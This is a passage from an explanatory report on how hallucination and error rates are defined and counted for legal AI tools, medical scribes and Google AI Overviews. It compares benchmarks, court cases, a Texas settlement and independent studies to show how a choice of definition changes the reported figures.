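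The same LLRX review describes a randomized trial in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave legal tasks to 127 law students and evaluated their finished work instead of a tool's raw answers. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive. A law firm may find this kind of result more useful than an error rate for raw answers, because it accounts for whether users catch the tool's mistakes.

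### When one false statement costs the whole score

By late 2026, tests had moved from single questions to whole assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a client's documents and must produce work that a lawyer could review. In one example, the agent reads contracts and writes a report on what happens to them if the client's acquisition target changes ownership. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and the work passes only if it meets all of them.

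Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 of these tasks, which Harvey keeps private. Harvey had found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred, so the two companies added a check of every document against the task's source files. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor errors are recorded but do not affect the score.

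Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the individual criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9% overall. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the highest overall score, 20.8%. It met 94.4% of the criteria and averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four across all 120 tasks.

Vals AI runs the same benchmark, but its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) does not describe any such penalty. The table compares three models that appear in both sets of results.

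| | Material hallucinations per task | Score with the penalty | Score in the Vals run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below the other two in the Vals run but above them when hallucinations are penalized. The penalty probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all, because the two firms used different judge models and settings, and Vals AI warns against comparing their scores directly.

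The penalty suits legal work, where a single false statement about a contract can make a whole report unsafe to use. It also makes the result depend on how the testers separate material errors from minor ones. The Stanford graders avoided that judgment by counting every false statement, so a trivial slip counted as much as a reversed holding. Both methods are defensible, but a vendor that switched from one to the other could report a large improvement without changing its product.

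The benchmark mostly compares general models. Vals lists 44 models and Artificial Analysis shows its top 15, but neither list includes a product from the market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

### Real cases and false quotations in court

By the start of June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin contained 1,058 US cases about improper use of AI in court filings, according to UNC Law Library. About 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. We can't calculate any product's error rate from these numbers, because they include only mistakes that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

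One of the rulings, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), concerned a specialist tool. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was representing a man appealing his sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the brief, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

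Every authority at issue was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources the brief cited for them, and the brief misdescribed two earlier decisions. For instance, it claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence that the court had in fact upheld. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to check them. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

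The judges used "hallucinations" narrowly, to mean fictitious cases, but wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". They also cited Magesh and colleagues in warning lawyers that tools from trusted providers can introduce errors. The law firm Kegler Brown similarly concludes from *Farris* and another recent appeal that lawyers are responsible for what they say about real cases, even when an AI tool wrote the summary.

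*Farris* is a single case, so it is little evidence of how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, but it shows that errors outside the narrow definition can do serious harm. Howe's client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

Both publishers have since used "hallucination" more broadly. LexisNexis plans to label suspected hallucinations in the court decisions it publishes, and a representative told UNC Law Library that the labels would cover fictional holdings attributed to real cases. By that standard, some of Lexis+ AI's answers in 2024 contained hallucinations even though their links worked. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) lists citing "actual cases for erroneous propositions" as a form of hallucination and describes it as no less troubling than citing cases that don't exist. This definition is close to Stanford's, under which Westlaw's tool had a hallucination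 rate of 33%.

Thomson Reuters now has a benchmark that separates invented authorities from real ones that don't support the claim. Tyler Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, describes it in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026). He considers the second kind of error potentially more dangerous because the citation looks right. In a test on 50 complex tasks, experienced lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40%. The post does not give a rate for either kind of citation error.

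## Medical products: severe errors, fabrications and omissions

During a test consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, but then chose a wrist brace. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, recorded that the clinician had applied the spica. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) takes the example from a study in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes.

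The note was plainly wrong, but testers could disagree about how much the mistake should count. A wrong splint will probably do less damage than a wrong dose of insulin, and testers can count the two equally or leave the splint out of the error rate. They also have to decide whether an omission is an error. A note is a summary, so it has to leave out most of what people said, such as small talk about parking. But leaving out a patient's chest pain could do as much harm as inventing a symptom.

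### One batch of notes, several error rates

Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes, and doctors compare each one with a recording of the consultation. They find no errors in 600 notes and one error in each of the other 400. Some errors are fabrications, which state things nobody said. Others are wrong details, which distort something somebody said, such as the name of a drug. The rest are omissions. The doctors call an error severe if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

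| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Wrong details | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Omissions | 25 | 235 | 260 |
| **All errors** | **40** | **360** | **400** |

The share of notes with an error is 40% if any error counts, 8% if only fabrications count, and 0.5% if only severe fabrications count. Counting only severe fabrications leaves out 35 of the 40 errors that could change a patient's care. A vendor could lower the rate further by reporting errors per sentence instead of per note. At 30 sentences per note, five severe fabrications in 1,000 notes come to about one in 6,000 sentences.

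Error rates from real notes can fall just as steeply when only severe errors count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarised 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% left out relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Across both models, 157 of the 200 summaries had at least one error. The researchers scored each error's potential for harm on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. The share of faulty summaries is therefore 79% if all errors count, and at most 1.5% if only those scoring 4 or higher do. Both models are now old, so neither rate is a good guide to current products.

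### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. According to D Magazine, the software can reduce as many as 6,000 pages to about 150 words, which doctors and nurses use when they hand a patient over to the next shift.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The press release gave a "hallucination rate of <.001" at the top and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% in the text below. These are the same number, but only the second is limited to severe cases. D Magazine, citing the company, reported that 0.1% of the summaries had errors. The publicity therefore used the same figure for severe hallucinations, all hallucinations and all errors.

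The figures that later drew the Texas Attorney General's attention were a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, although a buyer could easily take them for separate results about two grades of error.

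A rate of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 severe hallucinations in a million summaries, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 allows up to ten. The difference may reflect real improvement. The company's chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly and on track to fall below one in a million. But ".001" (0.1%) and "0.001%" (1 in 100,000) also look almost identical, and neither the state's announcement nor the company's reply explains how the two figures are related.

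The rate was calculated per summary, and each patient had about 14 summaries on average. If a thousand severe hallucinations had each affected a different patient, 1.4% of patients would have had one, even though the rate per summary was 0.1%.

Pieces described its severity scale as an "independently developed risk-classification system" that had taken several years to build. However, the company did not explain what made a hallucination severe in either its 2023 press release or its reply to the state. D Magazine reported that a second AI system flagged questionable summaries and sent them to the company's own board-certified physicians, and that the doctor treating the patient could also edit the text. This process is a sensible way to catch mistakes but unreliable for estimating how often they occur, because the company's physicians would not see a hallucination that the second system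 missed. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would also need to read a very large random sample of the unflagged summaries, based on the rule of three.

On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced the outcome of the state's investigation into Pieces in a press release. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. The state alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products. It concluded that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

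The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement with no financial penalty. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* describes its terms. When Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documentation that covers:

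- the types of data and models behind the product
- its intended uses
- its known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients and healthcare providers
- any misuse that makes inaccurate outputs or harm more likely

The agreement lasts five years, although the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate". In a statement reported by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which covered only how the company reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no shared system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital stays.

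The state's announcement gives no error rate, and the company settled without withdrawing its denial, so the case does not establish how often the summaries were wrong. Pieces may have counted correctly under its own definition. It is right that there is no industry standard, but that is a weak defence of the advertisements, because without one hospitals can't know what "severe" means unless the vendor tells them. The settlement now requires the company to include its definition and method with any severe error rate it advertises.

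### Grading errors by harm

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the way errors are defined. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations, and had doctors check the resulting 450 notes against the consultation transcripts. Two doctors read every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

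A sentence in a note counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. The doctors graded it "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Of the 191, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact, and the rest mixed up topics or speculated about causes. A "fabrication rate" for the same notes would therefore be less than half the hallucination rate.

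Asgari and colleagues then graded the consequences of the major errors on a second scale, which runs from "minor" to "catastrophic" and also has a "major" grade. On this scale, one patient's death is major, and only harm to several patients can be catastrophic. If a note includes an order for a blood test that nobody mentioned, the error could be major on the first scale because it changes the patient's management, but minor on the second because it only inconveniences the patient. A vendor that advertised a rate of "major" errors under this framework would have to say which scale it meant.

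Abridge, another company that sells scribes, grades unsupported claims differently. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* first gives each claim in a note one of five grades for support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned or contradicted. If a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar but never say "diabetes", a mention of diabetes in the note counts as a reasonable inference, though a strict groundedness check might fail it.

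Claims without direct support then get one of three severity grades. "Major" applies if most clinicians would expect the claim to affect care badly or see a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. "Moderate" applies if some negative effect is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and "minimal" applies if there is little or no effect. The unnecessary blood test would probably be moderate here, although it could be major on Asgari and colleagues' first scale.

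Grading errors by severity is useful because an unweighted rate can hide the errors that matter. A scribe that often writes "left" for "right" could have the same score as one that often misspells the name of a patient's employer. Engineers with limited time should fix the left-right errors first. But grades are predictions of what would happen if nobody caught the mistake, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about them. Severe errors are also rarer, so measuring their rate takes many more notes. If a vendor publishes the rate for all errors next to the rate for severe ones, buyers can at least see how much the grading removed.

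Abridge's paper also reports that the company's detection model caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. This figure is the detector's sensitivity, which readers could easily mistake for an accuracy score. The number of unsupported claims left in finished notes also depends on how many the first drafts contain and how well the system corrects them, and the paper gives no rate for either.

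### When leaving something out is an error

Abridge's two scales apply only to claims that appear in a note, so omissions are not graded. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions by checking whether each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript appeared in the note. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major.

They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

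| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major | 84 | 286 |
| Major, average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The published percentages understate how much more common omissions were than hallucinations. Omissions were measured as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and transcripts averaged about 110 sentences while notes averaged only 29. The transcript total also included greetings and asides that the scribe didn't need to record. Per note, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

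A vendor can lower its hallucination rate by deleting text. In one of Abridge's examples, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro, but the draft note lists Prozac. Abridge's system can correct a flagged claim, delete it, or treat it as a false alarm, and here it changes the drug to Lexapro. If it had deleted the sentence, the note would contain no hallucination, but the next doctor would not learn that the patient takes an antidepressant. Tortus' *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* describes a "simple mode" that always deletes the flagged text. The company argues that a deletion can't introduce a new error, which is true if omissions don't count as errors.

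Doctors who review a draft may also find omissions harder to catch. They can compare each sentence with what they remember, but nothing in the draft shows what is missing. This is a good reason to count omissions, even though it takes more work. Some vendors treat them as errors. System C, a health software company, gives the example of a summary that leaves out a patient's report of chest pain.

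The main objection to counting omissions as errors is that a summary is meant to leave things out. When Pieces' software turned 6,000 pages into 150 words, it omitted almost everything, and only a clinician could say which omissions were mistakes. Asgari and colleagues accept that the best omission rate depends on the context and the reader.

Counting is easier if the testers list the required items in advance. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test on simulated medication histories, compared an AI scribe's record with a human's on 2,160 items, such as drug names and strengths. The scribe got 36 items wrong and left out 10. In one of the errors, it recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. If it had left the allergy field blank, that would have been an omission, and a vendor that counted only false statements could have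 ignored it.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Omissions were also the most common problem in a government test of commercial scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors whose scribes doctors and other health professionals could buy. It had sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals then evaluated the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments and found at least one type of inaccuracy for each of the 20:

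- Nine scribes fabricated information. Some notes contained referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others stated that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The audit also gives a lower figure for omissions. Six of the 20 scribes missed some or all of the mental health details across both tests, and the audit's chart uses only this figure for omissions. A reader who looked only at the chart would think omissions were the least common of the three problems.

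The auditors call only the first group hallucinations and classify wrong drugs as "incorrect information". Asgari and colleagues would have counted a wrong drug as a hallucination, because the transcript didn't support it. A vendor using the audit's labels could truthfully report no hallucinations in a note that named the wrong drug.

Accuracy had little influence on which vendors were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 points in total but no minimum score on any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

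Supply Ontario disagreed with the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying the weighting was appropriate if the mandatory first-stage criteria were also counted. But in that stage vendors only had to attest that they met the requirements, so the two recordings were the only direct test of accuracy that the auditors describe. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It will also study whether scribes could require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note.

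Two consultations are enough to show that these products could make serious mistakes on ordinary tasks and that the problem was not limited to one or two vendors, but far too few to give an error rate for any single product. If a scribe makes an error in one of two notes, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Combining the 20 results would not give a reliable rate for scribes in general either, because all the vendors used the same recordings. If the doctor in one recording mumbled the name of the drug, that might explain many of the twelve wrong prescriptions.

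The share of vendors with a problem also differs from the share of notes with a problem. If "across both tests" means that six scribes missed mental health details in both of their notes, and another eleven did so in only one, then 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had the problem, compared with 85% of vendors.

Other features of the test could have made the products look better or worse than they were in use. The vendors made the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nothing stopped a vendor from running a recording several times and submitting the best result. But the tests took place before the approved list took effect in April 2025, and many of the products have probably improved since they were tested.

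The auditors pointed to England as an example of stricter rules, where guidance tells health service organisations to use only scribes that vendors have registered as medical devices. But in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that regulators treated none of the 27 scribes in use as a medical device. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found that scribes there also recorded wrong drug names and diagnoses.

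### Comparing scribes with doctors and with each other

Doctors' own notes also contain mistakes, so an AI scribe's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. They report fewer major errors than this in their best experiments, but the human figure includes errors of every severity because the earlier study didn't grade them by harm. One of the two best experiments produced 10 major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes. That is 0.4 major omissions per note but about 3.4 omissions in total, only slightly fewer than the four in human-written notes.

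Direct comparisons of doctors' and AI notes differ on which have more hallucinations and which have more omissions. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial in an outpatient clinic, found the reverse. On scales from 0 to 5, doctors' notes scored higher for accuracy (4.83 to 4.67), and the scribe's scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 to 3.94). The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, so the small gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

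The ratio of hallucinations to omissions also varies between AI systems. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a 2026 study at a Japanese hospital, used Asgari and colleagues' definitions of major and minor errors. It found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission, also major. In the Tortus experiments, omissions outnumbered hallucinations by nine to one. A buyer therefore can't estimate a product's omissions from its hallucination rate.

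Tests in hospitals and clinics are more realistic than tests on simulated consultations, but they are often small or depend on the users' own checks. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges, in which doctors used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety ratings, 88 had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm and none was likely to cause severe harm. These results are reassuring about common dangers, but with only 100 summaries, the true rate of severe errors could be as high as 3%. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), doctors and other providers audited a random selection of their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. They may well have missed some omissions, for the same reason that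 reviewers do.

Tests of medical chatbots, which answer questions instead of writing notes, also differ on what they count as a hallucination. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, reviewers checked 432 answers about heart failure and counted a false statement as a hallucination only if it was clinically meaningful. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a much broader definition, which includes making unsafe recommendations, ignoring information the user provided and failing to follow instructions. Under this definition, an answer that ignored a patient's stated allergy would be a hallucination even if every sentence in it were true.

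Published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' result, which is a share of sentences. They don't give the share of notes with a hallucination, but their counts show it was at most 36%. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. Even if every other hallucination fell in a different note, only 162 of the 450 notes contained one. Kornblith's figure for GPT-4 was 42% of summaries. The two studies used different material, but the almost thirtyfold gap between 1.47% and 42% could have been quite small if both had counted notes.

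## Search summaries: correct answers with unsupported links

People who search with Google get an AI tool by default, whereas hospitals and law firms choose theirs. Google displays an AI Overview above the results of many searches. This is a short answer that one of its Gemini models writes from web pages, with links to sources. Google launched the feature across the United States in May 2024, and it had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026).

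### What Google meant by "hallucinate"

Soon after the launch, people began sharing screenshots of strange overviews. Some were fake, but others were real, including one that used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" and one that suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google responded in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" as other products built on language models might, because they show only information backed up by top web results. Google said that when an overview was wrong, the system had usually misread the query, missed a nuance of language on a web page, or had little good information to draw on.

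Google's use of "hallucination" is close to the strict sense in research on automatic summaries. The satirical article about rocks had reappeared on a geological software company's website, and the overview correctly linked to it. Google attributed the error to a gap in the available information rather than a hallucination, but it was a hallucination under the Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which covers any false information. Google's wording excludes most of the mistakes that a user would notice, and the qualifiers "generally" and "in the ways that other LLM products might" make the rest of its claim hard to disprove.

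In the same post, Google also claimed that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page, but it gave no accuracy figure for either. It said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview produced a violation of its content policies. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content and excludes factual errors such as a wrong date, though a reader could easily mistake it for an error rate. A unique query presumably counts once, however many people type it.

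### One dataset, three headlines

In 2025 the New York Times asked Oumi to measure how accurate overviews were. Oumi ran the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA as Google searches, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Its software typed each question into a browser, took a screenshot of any overview and downloaded the linked passages. GPT-5 then checked whether the overview gave the reference answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's own groundedness checker, compared each claim with the cited passages.

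The Times published the results in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald's reprint of the article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. But the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%.

Oumi gives a fuller breakdown for February, covering 1,609 overviews that made 4,876 claims between them.

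| What Oumi counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 1,472 of 1,609 | 91% |
| Claims that the cited passages support | about 3,270 of 4,876 | 67% |
| Overviews with the right answer and support for every claim | 630 of 1,609 | 39% |

Either Google or a critic could truthfully publicize its preferred figure, the first for Google and the third for the critic. The two figures differ by the 842 overviews that gave the right answer but made at least one unsupported claim. Oumi used a fourth figure in its headline, calling 50% of overviews "untrustworthy". But it defines a trustworthy overview as both correct and fully supported, and by that definition 61% were untrustworthy.

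The second and third figures differ mainly because one counts claims and the other counts whole overviews. Overviews made three claims on average. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of three-claim overviews would be fully supported. The actual share was higher, probably because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews and because some overviews made only one or two claims.

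None of the three figures measures the share of overviews free of false statements. GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, so an overview could give the right year for a museum's opening, put the museum in the wrong city, and still count as correct. An unsupported claim can also be true. HallOumi++ has separate labels for "common knowledge", "embellishment" and "lie", which differ greatly in seriousness, but the published totals don't distinguish between them.

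In one of the Times's examples, the overview was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum and said 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One link led to a Facebook post with no date, another to a vague travel blog, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another example, the overview was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organization's list of members, which includes him. Under Google's 2024 post, the first mistake would probably count as poor information and the second as misreading, so neither would count as a hallucination.

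A false answer can also be fully supported by its source. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking himself first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited the championship.

### Whether support got worse

The rise from 37% to 56% is based on 158 questions, far fewer than the article's 4,326 searches. To compare the two Gemini versions fairly, Oumi used only the questions for which it had reliable overviews and citations in both rounds.

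| Same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The columns add up to 100%, so 37% and 56% are shares of all overviews, but the Times reported them as shares of correct answers. Among correct answers, the unsupported share rose from 42% to 60%.

Even with only 158 questions, an increase of 19 points is unlikely to be luck, since the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The improvement in accuracy on the same questions, from 89% to 94%, could be luck. Oumi suggests that models that reason before answering may hallucinate more. Alternatively, Gemini 3 may have written longer overviews, with more chances to include an unsupported claim. The comparison doesn't include the number of claims per overview, so it can't rule this out.

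### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It said that SimpleQA contained incorrect information and that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". In a July statement to Ortiz, it added that the study "uses one AI to grade another".

The complaint about incorrect information has some merit. OpenAI's own check suggested that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If the overviews answered all of those sensibly and GPT-5 marked them wrong, the true error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected edition. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because three points would be a third of the errors in dispute. Google's researchers also removed easy questions as well as correcting faulty ones, and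 the effects of those changes on the scores could have offset each other. But faulty reference answers can't explain the unsupported claims, because HallOumi++ compared those with the cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answers.

Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection about unrepresentative queries was "somewhat valid". SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so overviews probably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions about settled facts. But SimpleQA leaves out facts that change. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline about it appeared just below. The 9% figure could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary use.

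Google could settle the matter by testing a sample of real searches and publishing the results. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, points out that the company has not released comprehensive, independently verified figures. The Times cites a Google test in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and calls the results similar to Oumi's. But that test measured the model on its own, and Google says overviews are more accurate because they draw on its search engine first.

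Google has little basis for objecting to AI grading in principle, since its own FACTS tests rely on judge models, but it is fair to ask whether Oumi's judges were good enough. Oumi's staff checked small samples by hand, and on 25 accurate overviews they found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. If a false positive means flagging a supported overview, zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Even at that rate, and with 3% of unsupported overviews missed, the estimated share of correct overviews with an unsupported claim would fall only from 57% to about 54%.

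Oumi is also imprecise about the models in its account of the hand check. It names HallOumi, the public version of the checker, although the study used HallOumi++, and it names GPT-4 as the judge of accuracy, although it names GPT-5 in the rest of the post.

The searches that Oumi left out matter more. It kept an overview only if every link pointed to a specific passage and the software could find that passage. After Oumi also excluded searches that produced no overview, 1,609 of the 4,326 searches remained, or 37%. Overviews with traceable links may well have better support than the rest, but nobody has measured this. Oumi also couldn't see what text Gemini had received, so it assumed Gemini had received only the linked passages and each page's title and address. If Gemini took a fact from further down the same page, Oumi would have counted the claim as unsupported.

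Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, although it doesn't sell a search engine. The post that reports the study also advertises the company's platform for building models like HallOumi and offers new users free credits. This is not evidence that the figures are wrong, but outsiders could not rerun the check with the same tool because HallOumi++ was not public when the study appeared.

### Checking against the whole page

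Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), at Washington University in St. Louis, ran a similar test that spring for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* but compared overviews with the full text of the cited pages. They entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April and collected 7,583 overviews. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and checked each one.

Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Claims passed even if the sources supported them only in broader terms.

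| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport |
| Checked against | Linked passages | Full text of linked pages |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with support for every claim | 39% to 48% | 42% |

(Oumi's last figure is a range because it does not report how many of the wrong overviews had full support.)

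Oumi's error rate per claim is three times the second study's, but both studies found full support for a similar share of overviews. Each overview in the second study made about four times as many claims, so it had more chances to include an unsupported one. Much of the difference per claim probably comes from whether claims were checked against a passage or a whole page, though the searches also differed.

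The 11% could be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not retrieve social media posts or videos, which made up 14% of the links. If these supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The 11% could also be too low. People rechecked 100 of the judge's verdicts, but only 40 were passes, and two of those were too generous. If the same share of all passed claims, one in twenty, lacked support, the rate would rise to about 15%.

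The study also tested Google's statement that top web results back up its overviews. About 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On average, these sites were slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear, so citing them isn't necessarily a fault. But few users would guess from the phrase "top web results" that the overviews cite sites from outside the first page.

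### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most widely repeated claim in the Times article is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, and that the 9% error rate on SimpleQA also applies to ordinary searches.

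The first assumption is false. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of searches produce an overview and estimates 616 million errors a day, or about 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues got overviews for only 13.7% of their searches, although the share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. The second assumption is doubtful, for the reasons Google gave. The table shows wrong answers per hour, in millions, and includes two lower error rates for illustration.

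| Searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Half | 26 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 13.7% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

"Tens of millions" is therefore correct only if the error rate is high and overviews appear on a large share of searches. "Millions" is easier to defend. Even the smallest figure in the table comes to about 19 million wrong answers a day. The 13.7% figure may be too low for Google as a whole, because trending searches are mostly short phrases, which seldom trigger overviews.

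### How journalists graded news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists rather than AI grade the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers considered including AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't display them for current news questions.

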